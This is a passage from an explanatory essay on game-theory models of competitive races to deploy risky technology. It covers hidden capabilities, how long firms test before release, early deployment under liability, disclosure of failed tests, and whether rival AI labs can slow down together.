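Luck can even have the opposite effect to the one Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. With e = 1/2, μ = 1 and no luck, the risk is 56% with private capabilities and 42% with public ones. With luck (m = 8), it is about 25% with private capabilities and 29% with public ones. Luck makes both races safer, but it reduces risk more when firms cannot see each other's capabilities. The case for openness in these models therefore depends on firms not minding losing too much and on capability not mattering too much. A less decisive race does not strengthen that case in either of these examples.

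The published paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness matters as much as the winner's, each firm gets only half the benefit of its own safety. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no luck, two firms that know nothing then choose safety of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

### How far behind is the laggard?

In these models a firm makes one choice and cannot wait to learn more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let firms wait and find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

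In the model, two rivals each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period a rival has some chance of moving up a level, and it can deploy the technology or wait. It may deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe. In one example, deploying the most powerful version at a lower level has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and deploying a version one step weaker has a 1% chance.

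Suppose A is at level 2 and B is at level 1. B can deploy only the most powerful version it knows, so it must accept the 11% risk or wait. If B catches up, it can deploy the same version with a risk of only 1%, so B can be more dangerous when it is behind than when it is level with A.

Whether B gambles depends on how much it minds losing and on how well its basic version works. Under the conditions that Stafford and colleagues set out, the result turns on e multiplied by the chance that one deployment of the basic version ends the race:

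- If the product is high, B gambles, and the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie.
- If it is in a middle range, B waits until it catches up, and the tie is more dangerous.
- If it is very low, nobody deploys until the technology is safe.

Stafford and colleagues compare B to a runner. A runner who is slightly too far back may take a short cut, while one who is hopelessly behind gives up and one who is level has no need to cheat.

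In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the laggard becomes safer as the gap grows because a large gap leaves it little chance of winning. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can win by deploying first, however far behind it is. Which model fits better depends on the market. If customers would sign up for B's vans before A launched, even though A's software was better, then B is like the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, which is the more dangerous kind.

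Stafford and colleagues assume that rivals always know where they stand, so their model does not cover hidden capability. But they warn that a firm that reveals how its technology works, and not just how good it is, may help a rival that was too weak to compete become strong enough to gamble.

### When firms are wrong about each other

Firms in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu know the correct odds on a rival's capability even when they cannot see it. A firm that overestimates its rival can behave quite differently.

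If A leads by 0.5 in the earlier race with luck (e = 1/2, m = 8), and B knows this and assumes that A does too, B chooses safety of 0.63.

| What A believes about B | A's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 behind (the truth) | 0.96 | 11% |
| Level | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 ahead | 0.63 | 37% |

A's overestimate of B does the most harm here when it makes the race look close. A larger overestimate makes A partly give up, but the risk is still more than three times what it would be if A knew the truth. Showing A the truth would reduce the risk in both cases.

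Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of overestimation is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could instead of conceding. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

The example supports the idea that a false belief can start a race, but not that learning the truth will end one. The United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it knew it was ahead. The atomic bomb has a similar history. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Yet, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war.

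A leading firm could correct its rivals' mistakes by publishing what it can do, but it will not always want to. In Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, news of progress discourages a rival that cannot catch up but spurs on one that can. Secrecy also has a drawback that models of a single race leave out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer lag before deployment, which keeps a new capability hidden, lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly.

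## How long does a firm hold back a product when rivals' progress is secret?

In most of the models so far, a firm chooses its level of safety directly. In the race Bobtcheff and colleagues study, it instead chooses how long to keep testing a working product (the maturation time, m), without knowing whether a rival is about to release.

Each firm makes its breakthrough at a random date that only it observes. The first firm to release earns L(m), and the other earns nothing. L(m) starts at zero and rises with m until more work stops being worthwhile. Both firms know how likely breakthroughs are at each date, but neither learns that the other has a product until one of them releases.

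### The maturation condition

Suppose A has waited m months and B has not released. If A waits a little longer, for a time dt, its product becomes worth L′(m)dt more. But B releases in that time with probability h dt, where h is B's hazard rate of release, and A then loses all of L(m). A should wait as long as the gain exceeds the expected loss, and release when the two are equal:

L′(m) / L(m) = h

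The left side is the product's growth in value as a percentage of its present value. If B's hazard rate is 10% a month, A should keep testing as long as its product gains value at more than 10% a month.

Suppose the value is √m, so that early tests catch most of the faults and later ones catch fewer. Its growth rate is then 1/(2m), and the best wait is

m = 1/(2h)

At h = 0.1, A waits 5 months. At h = 0.2, it waits 2.5 months, and its product's quality is 29% lower (a factor of √2). The chance that B releases while A is testing is 39% in both cases, because A halves its testing time when h doubles.

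If A also discounts future earnings, its discount rate adds to h. A discount rate of 1% a month shortens the wait from 5 months to 4.5. If A had no rival, the same rate would limit its testing to 50 months.

### When the threat depends on the rival's patience

B chooses its own waiting time, so h depends on B's strategy. Suppose B's breakthrough arrives at a constant rate λ of 0.1 a month and B always waits the same time before releasing. The wait delays B's release but doesn't change the rate, so h = λ however long B waits. A's best reply is to wait 5 months, and so is B's, so the race is in equilibrium when both wait 5 months.

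The hazard rate differs from λ only if B's patience changes during the race. Let μ(τ) be the wait of a firm whose breakthrough comes at date τ. If later breakthroughs get longer waits, releases are more spread out than breakthroughs, and the hazard rate falls to λ/(1 + μ′). Putting this into the maturation condition gives the differential equation

μ′(τ) = λ(τ) × L(μ)/L′(μ) − 1

which in the example is μ′ = 2λμ − 1.

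Many paths satisfy this equation, but only one is an equilibrium. Suppose firms with a breakthrough on the first day waited 5.1 months instead of 5. The extra 0.1 would grow by a factor of e every five months, so a firm with a breakthrough two years into the race would test for 17 months, and one with a breakthrough after three years would test for more than 11 years. No firm would test for that long even without a rival. If firms with a first-day breakthrough waited 4.9 months instead, the wait would shrink to nothing for breakthroughs within 20 months. That path is not an equilibrium either, because an untested product is worth nothing and a firm can always gain by waiting a little.

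Bobtcheff and colleagues show that this game has a single equilibrium if the returns to waiting diminish fast enough and the longest worthwhile wait has an upper limit. This is surprising because each firm's patience encourages the other's, and games of that sort often have several equilibria. Firms therefore cannot sustain a longer wait by expecting each other to be patient, whereas in Polborn's race they could reach a safer outcome if each expected the other to be careful.

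Firms also react to competition they expect later. Suppose everyone knows that a new tool will double the rate of breakthroughs to 0.2 a month after month 12. A firm with a breakthrough after that date waits 2.5 months. A firm with a breakthrough in month 6 waits only 4.2 months, even though it releases before the tool exists. Firms with breakthroughs just before month 12 hurry because they will compete with users of the tool, firms with slightly earlier breakthroughs hurry in response, and so on back to the start. More generally, if nothing else changes, each product gets less testing than the one before when breakthroughs become steadily more frequent, and more when they become rarer.

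### Better at discovery or better at development?

Quality falls when firms get better at discovery or when more firms compete, because both raise the rate at which rivals release. Going from two firms to five gives each firm four rivals instead of one, so the wait falls from 5 months to 1.25 and quality halves. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, expect the most promising scientific projects to be the most rushed, because promising fields attract more rivals.

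Making firms better at development usually raises quality but may not make them wait longer. If better tools double a product's value at every stage of testing, its proportional growth rate, L′/L, is unchanged, so firms wait just as long and release products worth twice as much. If the tools mainly make later tests more useful, firms wait longer. For example, if value grows as m^(3/4) instead of m^(1/2), the wait rises from 5 months to 7.5. Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider firms that can adopt new tools during testing. If technical progress is slowing, firms that keep closer to the latest technology release better products, even if they spend less time on them.

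Rewards affect the wait in the same way. If customers pay in proportion to the square of quality, the product's value grows in proportion to m, and the wait doubles to 10 months. Paying the loser also lengthens the wait, because a firm then has less to lose if its rival wins. If the loser in the original example gets a prize of 1, the wait rises from 5 months to 7.8.

Rewarding one firm for quality can also make its rival more patient. Suppose only A's customers pay for the square of quality, and B knows this. If A and B both have breakthroughs at the start, each waits 7.4 months, although B would wait only 5 against a rival like itself. B can test for longer because A is less rushed to release. The effect on B fades for later breakthroughs, as A's wait rises towards 10 months and B's falls towards 5.

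The firm that is better at discovery also tests for longer. If A has breakthroughs at a rate of 0.2 a month and B at 0.1, both wait 3.7 months after a breakthrough at the very start. For later breakthroughs, A's wait rises towards 5 months and B's falls towards 2.5, because A has the less threatening rival. The faster discoverer in a race should therefore release the better product, but races with faster discoverers should produce worse products than races with slower ones. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest that something like this second effect occurred when Soviet mathematicians began competing with American ones after 1992. Americans in the fields that overlapped most with Soviet work published fewer papers, and those papers were cited less.

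Impatience can make a firm test for longer if its product needs approval. Bobtcheff and colleagues consider researchers who secure priority by submitting a paper first but wait longer for publication if the paper is less developed. A and B would be in the same position if a regulator gave the market to the first applicant but took longer to review a poorly tested product. Suppose the review lasts 100/m months after m months of testing, and B's hazard rate is 0.1 a month. A firm that discounts at 1% a month tests for 3.0 months before applying, while one that discounts at 2% tests for 4.1, because it minds a long review more. If the regulator halved its review times, the firm with the 1% rate would test for only 2.1 months.

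### Does secrecy buy time?

If A and B had breakthroughs on the same day and both knew it, each would want to release just before the other, and in equilibrium neither would wait. Because they don't know, each can wait 5 months. Bobtcheff and colleagues use Charles Darwin as an example of a researcher who lost the protection of not knowing about a rival's progress. In 1856 he was torn between writing a complete account of his theory and publishing a short summary to secure priority. In 1858 he learned from a parcel sent by Alfred Russel Wallace that Wallace had reached the same idea, and he decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages.

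But if A could see B's progress, it might see that B had nothing yet. Suppose A has its breakthrough first and can launch as soon as it sees B's software work. A then has no reason to launch earlier, unless more testing stops being worthwhile. It tests for about 10 months on average, twice as long as under secrecy, although in 39% of cases it tests for less than 5. If B could instead launch its untested version before A reacted, A would go back to waiting 5 months, and in those same 39% of cases B's untested vans would be on the road instead of A's. So whether secrecy makes products better depends partly on how fast a firm can respond to what it sees.

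#### When the market improves, not the product

*Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010), an earlier paper by two of the same economists, also models rivals who arrive secretly. But the payoff in that model depends only on the release date, not on how long a firm has had its product. Firms wait for the market or infrastructure to develop, so a firm that makes its breakthrough late is at no disadvantage.

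Suppose a van service loses money if launched before month 12 and is worth t − 12 if launched in month t, up to month 48. Breakthroughs again arrive at a rate of 0.1 a month. From month 22, the value grows by less than 10% a month, so any firm with a breakthrough launches at once. Firms that are ready earlier cannot all wait until month 22, because each would want to launch just before the others. They spread out their launches so that every date is equally attractive.

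A launch in month 22 is worth 10, but the chance that the rival has not had its breakthrough by then is only 11%, so waiting until then is worth 1.1 on average. Launches therefore begin just after month 13, when the service is worth 1.1 and a firm can get that amount for certain. Each firm's hazard rate of launching starts at about 0.9 a month and falls to 0.1 by month 22. After that it follows the rate of breakthroughs, so it rises again if breakthroughs become more frequent. The model predicts a rush of launches soon after the market becomes profitable, followed by a lull and perhaps a second rise.

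A should also interpret B's silence differently over time. When launches begin, A estimates a 73% chance that B has a working product. If B is still silent in month 22, A can be sure that B has none. A still launches as soon as it can, because B might have its breakthrough the following week.

If both firms were known to be ready from the start, one would launch in month 12 and gain nothing. With secrecy, a firm that is ready early expects to gain 1.1, compared with 36 if it had no rival. If breakthroughs were half as frequent, launches would begin around month 16 and the expected gain would rise to 4.0. Secrecy therefore reduces the pressure to launch early only to the extent that firms think they may not have a rival yet.

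#### When progress comes in jumps

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model two firms whose products improve in random jumps that the other firm cannot see. Each pays for research until one of them releases. In one equilibrium, a firm releases once its product passes a quality threshold. This threshold falls over time because a rival that has been working longer is more likely to be close to releasing. Late releases should therefore have lower quality than early ones.

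A simplified version shows how far standards can fall. Suppose improvements arrive at rate ρ and are worth 1 on average, with small ones more common than large ones (an exponential distribution). Research costs c a month, the loser gets nothing and firms hardly discount the future. Late in the race, A should assume that B will release after its next improvement, whatever its size. Waiting then earns A an average of ρ − c a month and puts its product's value z at risk at rate ρ, so A releases when

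z = 1 − c/ρ

At the start, B has nothing, and only an improvement larger than z would make it release. The probability that an improvement is that large is e^(−z), so the threshold is higher:

z × e^(−z) = 1 − c/ρ

If research costs use up 65% of the expected gain, the threshold starts at 0.72 and falls towards 0.35.

Hopenhayn and Squintani find that, under some technical conditions, the race ends sooner on average when firms can see each other's progress. In a secret race, the threshold for release falls to its lowest level only in the long run. When progress is visible, firms release by the time their average progress reaches that level. This differs from the case in which A could watch B and test for 10 months, because a firm that sees its rival improve in this race cannot count on releasing first. Even with secrecy, firms release too early to maximize their joint profit, at least late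 in the race, and they do so throughout the race if the loser's payoff doesn't depend on the quality of the winner's product.

A bigger prize can make firms wait longer. Stronger patents raise both the value of today's product and the value of improving it. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the second effect is larger when research is expensive compared with turning the result into a product. In the simplified version, doubling the value of every improvement raises the late quality threshold from 0.35 to 0.68.

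### Safety that buyers do not pay for

Firms in all three models decide how long to wait based only on what they will earn. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' account of innovation quality, those earnings are the price buyers will pay. Pedestrians' safety therefore affects how long a firm waits only if buyers pay for it.

Suppose A's software earns 1 for its speed, which testing does not change. Testing for m months adds √m to its safety, and buyers pay for a share s of that. The product is then worth 1 + s√m to A, and the maturation condition becomes

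s / (2√m) = h × (1 + s√m)

| Share of added safety that buyers pay for | Testing time, h = 0.05 a month | Testing time, h = 0.1 a month |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.3 months | 3.2 months |
| Half | 5.4 months | 2.1 months |
| A quarter | 3.0 months | 1.0 months |
| A tenth | 0.8 months | 0.2 months |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Competition reduces testing more when buyers pay for less of the safety. Doubling the hazard rate cuts testing by 56% in the top row and by 73% in the row where buyers pay for a tenth. When a firm earns little from safety, testing longer risks nearly all its revenue from speed for a small gain, so even a modest threat from rivals makes it stop testing.

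A more capable product gets less testing for the same reason. If A's software earned 2 for its speed instead of 1, A would test for only as long as if buyers paid for half as much of its safety. But some tests may find faults that delay parcels as well as faults that injure people. Buyers who pay for prompt delivery then also pay for safety without meaning to, and the firm tests for longer.

In the bottom row, A releases at once whether or not it has a rival. Secrecy cannot help, because it can only reduce A's fear of losing the race, and A has no reason to wait even if it is certain to win. Liability for injuries would give A a reason to test, and fearing B less would then lead it to test for longer.

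## When do firms deploy before safety tests are complete?

In the models of maturation time, firms know what each extra month of testing adds to a product, but a firm with a new technology may not know whether the technology is dangerous. It can find out by testing the product, deploying it, or watching what happens when a rival deploys something similar. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two such firms and finds that competition can cause too much or too little early deployment.

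The model has two periods. Suppose firms A and B each have van software that may contain a dangerous fault. Each firm can deploy now, or test in the first period and deploy in the second. Deploying now shows everyone whether the software is safe, and a firm whose software proves dangerous withdraws it before the second period. Tests never find a fault in safe software, but they may miss a real one, and each firm keeps its test results private.

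A firm alone on the market earns 1 per period if its software is safe. If its software is dangerous, the firm pays L in liability, which may be far less than the harm to society. If both firms are on the market, they split it, and a firm with dangerous software pays L/2. A firm that deploys alone in the first period keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the other joins later.

### A race that neither firm wants

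When tests are perfect, deploying early teaches a firm nothing that it could not learn by testing. If the software is dangerous with probability 1/2 and L is 1.2, a lone firm that deployed now would expect to earn 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1 in the first period, so it should test first.

With a rival, A also has to think about its market share in the second period. When it deployed affects that share only if both programs are safe. If A's is dangerous, A will not be on the market, and if only A's is safe, A will have the whole market anyway. If both are safe, deploying now raises A's share from 1/2 to k when B waits, and from 1 − k to 1/2 when B deploys. The increase is k − 1/2 in both cases. If the two periods count equally, A gains by deploying now when

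- (chance that both are safe) × (k − 1/2) > 0.1, if B waits
- (chance that both are safe) × (k − 1/2) > 0.05, if B deploys

The second hurdle is lower because A would serve only half the market and so bear only half the expected loss.

Let k be 0.8. If the two programs have nothing in common, both are safe 25% of the time. If they are similar enough that one is safe in 90% of the cases where the other is, both are safe 45% of the time.

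| First period | A's expected profit, similar programs | A's expected profit, unrelated programs |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| Both deploy | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| Only A deploys | 0.310 | 0.350 |
| Only B deploys | 0.140 | 0.300 |

When firms A and B have similar programs, each does better by deploying now, whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy, although each would earn more if both waited. There is a 55% chance that at least one of them puts dangerous software on the road, even though perfect tests would have caught every fault.

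With unrelated programs, A should deploy if B does and wait if B waits, so there are two equilibria. In the worse one, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out, each firm deploys only because it expects the other to. If A could show B that it was waiting and could not reverse that decision before B chose, B would wait too. With similar programs, this would not help, because B would deploy anyway.

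Firms with similar technologies have more reason to deploy early, because a firm whose software is safe is more likely to face a rival whose software is also safe. Choi and colleagues think this matters for AI because many products build on the same few models. However, the effect is large only when faults are fairly likely. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of occurring and would cost the firm 120 times its profit for a period. Deploying early is still the better choice whatever the rival does, but similarity hardly matters, because both programs are safe at least 98% of the time.

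Firms can race even when liability is high enough for a lone firm to choose what is best for society. Suppose dangerous software does harm of 2.4, while safe software gives the firm a profit of 1 and its customers a benefit of 1. A lone firm that pays for half the harm, or 1.2, also receives half the benefit, so it makes the socially best choice. Two firms with similar programs still race at that level of liability. Choi and colleagues would keep liability there and look for ways to weaken the first-mover advantage or make technologies more varied. Raising liability above 1.54 would also work in this example, because each firm would then wait whatever the other did. With imperfect tests, however, the same increase could also keep firms from deploying products that had passed.

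### Letting the other firm find out

Real tests miss some dangerous software, so a firm can learn from a rival's deployment. Suppose tests catch 90% of dangerous programs and firm A's software passes. A's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 9%. If firm B has already deployed similar software, A's estimate falls further to 1% if B's software proved safe, but rises to 47% if it proved dangerous. In the second case, A should stay out of the market even though its own software passed.

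A firm that waits gets this information for free, while B bears the cost of producing it. Suppose the two programs are either both safe or both dangerous, with a 60% chance that they are dangerous, and tests catch only 70% of faults. Liability and the first-mover advantage are as before.

| First period | A's expected profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Both deploy | 0.04 | 0.08 |
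| Only A deploys | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only B deploys | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Now A does better by waiting, whatever B does. Neither firm deploys, although together they would earn more than twice as much if at least one did. A firm may also wait when the programs are unrelated, hoping that its rival's software will fail and leave it the whole market.

The loss here is to the firms' profits, and waiting is still safer. The probability that dangerous software reaches the road is 60% if either firm deploys now and 31% if both wait and rely on their imperfect tests. Choi and colleagues show that when the harm to society is large enough, society is better off if both firms wait, unless the second period counts for much more than the first (about twice as much in this example). The second period could easily count for that much, since a firm might test for months and sell for years. But the model then also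 scales up the damage from a fault that tests miss, whereas a real firm would probably withdraw the product soon after the first accidents.

Which failure can occur depends on how likely danger is. Choi and colleagues work this out for a liability of 1, equal to one period's profit. With k at 0.8, their formulas give these ranges:

| Chance that the software is dangerous | What competition can cause |
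|---|---|
| 50% to 62% | Both deploy early, although joint profit is higher if both wait |
| 62% to 73% | One or neither deploys early, although joint profit is higher if both do |
| Above 73% | No distortion, since waiting is best for each firm and for both together |

At low risk, the expected loss from deploying is small compared with the market share at stake. At higher risk, each firm would rather the other took the loss. Eventually the loss is so large that the information is not worth it even to both firms together. (Below 50%, deploying at once is profitable in itself, so firms would do it even if they coordinated.)

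Each failure occurs only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity. The table also assumes that firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. If they do not, fear of missing out can also cause a race in the second range. Better tests do not always reduce the problem when joint profit is the benchmark. They make each firm less eager to deploy early, but they also reduce the pair's benefit from early deployment, and that benefit may fall first.

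### What a rival's silence means

Choi's firms choose whether to deploy early before they have any test results, so B's decision to wait tells A nothing about what B has found. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, let firms go on testing while they decide, which makes a rival's silence informative. (Two of the three also worked on the maturation models.)

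Both firms are considering the same idea, such as vans that steer by camera alone. The idea is either sound for both or flawed for both. Launching costs I, and the first firm to launch earns 1 if the idea is sound. If the idea is flawed, each firm's tests reveal this at a constant hazard rate, and a firm that finds the flaw quietly drops out.

Suppose the idea is sound with probability 1/2, I is 0.7, and each firm's tests would reveal a flaw, if there is one, at a rate of 10% a month. A firm breaks even by launching when it is 70% sure that the idea is sound. If both firms publish their failures, they reach 70% after 4.2 months without a failure, and competition then makes them launch immediately.

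If failures stay private, A needs 8.5 months of its own tests to be 70% sure that the idea is sound. Suppose both firms plan to launch then, with a coin toss to decide the winner if both are still in the race. If the idea is flawed, B has probably dropped out by that time, so A is more likely to win when winning is worthless. Allowing for this, A can be only 60% sure that the idea is sound if it wins. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

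In equilibrium, each firm picks a random launch date after 8.5 months, with a median of about 13.5 months. While A waits, its clean tests raise its confidence and the lack of a launch by B lowers it. These effects cancel, so A's confidence stays at exactly 70%. In the earlier case of hidden capability, the lack of a launch reassured A because it suggested that B had no product. Here A knows that B has one and wonders why B has not launched it.

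The longer wait does not make a bad launch any less likely. The probability that some firm launches a flawed idea is 43% whether failures are published or private. Firms rely on two sets of tests for 4.2 months when failures are published. When failures are private, they wait just long enough to make up for the missing information, because competition prevents a longer wait. An earlier version of the paper, *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2021), points out that a government more worried than the firms about failed launches would prefer private results. Private results only delay failures, so this advantage disappears if the government cares as much about future harm as about present harm.

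A rule that makes only one firm publish does better. Suppose B must publish its failures and A need not. A then learns from both sets of tests, while B has to be wary because A may have failures it hasn't published. B is slow to launch, which gives A time to wait for stronger evidence. In the example, the probability that either firm launches a flawed idea falls from 43% to 18%. Such a rule would be hard to defend to B, which expects to earn nothing while A makes a profit. In the 2025 paper, rules requiring more disclosure from both firms can backfire when the winner takes everything, and work better when the loser also gets a substantial reward.

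Some firms learn from their rivals' failures. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite Krieger's (2021) finding that drug companies were more likely to abandon a project after a rival with similar technology dropped out, even though they then had one fewer competitor.

### When harm cannot be undone

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product before it does more damage. If it could not, deploying early to learn would be pointless, because nobody could act on what was learned, so the problem of too few firms deploying would disappear.

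Whether firms still deployed too early would depend on who paid for the harm. In the first example, if dangerous software kept costing A 1.2 each period, A would wait whatever B did. But if A's total liability were capped at 1.2, perhaps because a bankrupt firm cannot pay more, A and B would race much as before, and everyone else would suffer more harm.

In the model with private test results, a firm cannot recover the cost of launching, and the first launch ends the race. If a firm could recover more than 0.4 of its 0.7 launch cost after a failed launch, both firms would launch immediately without testing. The inference from silence does not depend on whether the public can recover from an accident, since the firms consider only their own costs.

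In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, harm is final and hits both firms, so neither can learn from the other's disaster. A firm pays I to deploy. With probability p the product is safe and earns V, and otherwise both firms lose D. If the loser of the race gets no share of V, A prefers deploying to letting B deploy when

V > I / p

but it expects to gain from deploying only when

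V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

With p = 0.9, I = 1 and D = 20, the thresholds are 1.11 and 3.33. The paper calls the range between them the "suicide region". At V = 2, for example, deploying is worth −1.2 to A and letting B deploy is worth −2. If we count both firms' losses, deployment is worthwhile only when V is above 5.56.

The comparison assumes that B will deploy if A does not. If A expected B to hold back, waiting would be worth 0, and A would wait too. At a fixed prize, this race therefore also has two equilibria, and firms end up in the worse one because each fears the other will deploy. A growing prize is more dangerous. If both firms expect V to pass 3.33, they know that deploying will eventually be worthwhile even without a rival. Each then wants to deploy just before the other, so deployment happens earlier, at a V closer to 1.11.

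The paper proposes two ways to raise the deployment threshold to 5.56: making the deploying firm liable for an extra 2D (40 in this example) or giving the loser 40% of the prize. It acknowledges that no firm could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral, so liability could at best provide part of the increase.

Hidden safety effort can make this race worse. Suppose A believes its own product is safe with probability 90% and B's with probability 85%. Keeping B from deploying first is then worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 to A, which covers the cost of deployment. A would deploy for any prize, however small, because it thinks B's product would be more dangerous. If neither firm can see the other's safety work, each may believe the other's product is the more dangerous one.

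## Can rivals slow down together if they see each other late?

In most of the races so far, each firm chooses only once, so it cannot reward its rival for being careful. Firms that develop a technology for years can react to each other, and one may slow down in the hope that the other will follow. Whether that works depends partly on the monitoring lag, the delay before a firm learns what its rival has done.

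In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they would like to slow down together. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes their remarks at the World Economic Forum in January. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer a slower pace, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. In September Amodei called for slower development, and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed him. *AI's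 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

None of this proves that rivals would slow down together. A firm gains when its rival slows down, so a firm that meant to keep racing would have the same reason to call for a joint slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that each lab could in theory slow down at any time, but the proposals depend on the others doing so too. The July statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) describes it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

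Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each firm would race even if it knew its rival had stopped, so a firm's promise to slow down if others did would be false. Fudenberg and Koh work out in two papers when such a promise would be true, and whether firms could then rely on it.

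### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms A and B start with equal capability and improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, because it would have to rebuild its teams and equipment, but it keeps selling what it has. A's profit rises with its own capability and falls with B's. While either firm is developing, a disaster may permanently destroy both firms' profits, at a hazard rate that depends on the more advanced firm's capability. The danger ends when both have stopped, which fits a technology that causes a disaster once it passes some unknown level, since firms that have survived at one level can safely stay there.

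Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh find a point that neither firm will pass. To locate it, imagine that B's capability stays fixed while A carries on. More development raises A's profit by some percentage but risks losing all of it, so A should stop when

growth rate of A's profit = hazard rate of disaster

If A's profit would grow at 50% a year, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40% a year, the hazard rate reaches the profit growth rate after ln(0.5/0.2)/0.4 = 2.3 years.

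If A stops at that point, B has nothing to gain by going on alone, so B stops too. A knows this, so it can stop without fear of falling behind. If both went on, A would face the same danger and also a stronger rival. Stopping would be better for A even if B's capability stayed fixed, so A has more reason to stop when B would also advance.

This limit can still be very dangerous. Suppose that A and B also compete for market share, and a firm that is a year ahead takes 73% of the market. When they are level, a small improvement wins customers quickly, so each firm's profit might grow at 80% a year if its rival stood still. With the same hazard rate as before, the limit is then 3.5 years, when the probability of a disaster is 78%. A firm whose rival never improved would stop after 1.9 years, when the probability is 44%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms that see each other perfectly always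 end up between these two points.

### Slow news

Now suppose that B learns of A's stop only after a random delay, with the news arriving at rate ω. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, read here in years, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25. The hazard rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. The danger exceeds the growth in profit from the start, so with instant news both firms would stop at once. In years' worth of current profit, A expects

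- 1 / 0.1 = 10 if both stop now
- 1 / (0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes
- 1 / (0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74 if A stops and B never finds out

If A stops and B follows as soon as it hears, A expects

0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω / (ω + 1.35)

The fraction measures how likely the news is to arrive while A still has profit to protect. The 1.35 is the sum of the discount rate, the hazard rate and the damage that B's progress does to A's profit before the news arrives.

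Stopping first is worth the same as racing when ω is 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 years. With a longer lag, neither firm wants to stop first, so racing forever is an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium a disaster is certain. The firms could still stop together if each expected the other to, but neither could bring that about alone.

The critical lag of 15 years is so long that the delay hardly seems a problem here. It is this long because the firms are patient and the race is very dangerous, so even a small chance of ending it is worth a lot to them. With a discount rate of 1 a year instead of 0.1, the critical lag would be 18 months.

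Faster news rules out racing forever but leaves a smaller problem, because each firm would rather stop second. The second firm keeps improving its product until it hears that the first has stopped, so it ends up ahead. With an average lag of one month, stopping second instead of first is worth about half a year's profit. But each month that both firms wait for the other to stop costs each of them slightly more than that, so the wait should be short. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if news is fast enough and some further conditions hold, the average distance by which firms overshoot the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

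### When firms doubt each other

A may also fear that B would carry on even after learning that A had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or "crazy", meaning that it never stops, and that neither knows which the other is. Trust here means the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational. In the example with an average lag of three years, there are three possibilities:

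- With trust below 7.5%, rational firms always race.
- With trust between 7.5% and 24%, rational firms may all stop at once or all race, depending on what they expect of each other.
- With trust above 24%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so rational firms can no longer be sure to race.

Even in the last case, two rational firms may fail to stop, but the probability of failure falls quickly as trust rises. With a three-month lag, for instance, it is at most 60% when trust is 8% and less than 0.5% when trust is 50%.

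As news gets faster, distrustful firms can become worse off before they become better off. The table shows what A expects to earn, in years of current profit, when trust is about 8%. The second and third columns assume that B, if rational, stops now. The last two assume that B, if rational, races until it hears that A has stopped.

| Average lag | A stops now as well | A waits for news that B has stopped | A stops first | A races forever |
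|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

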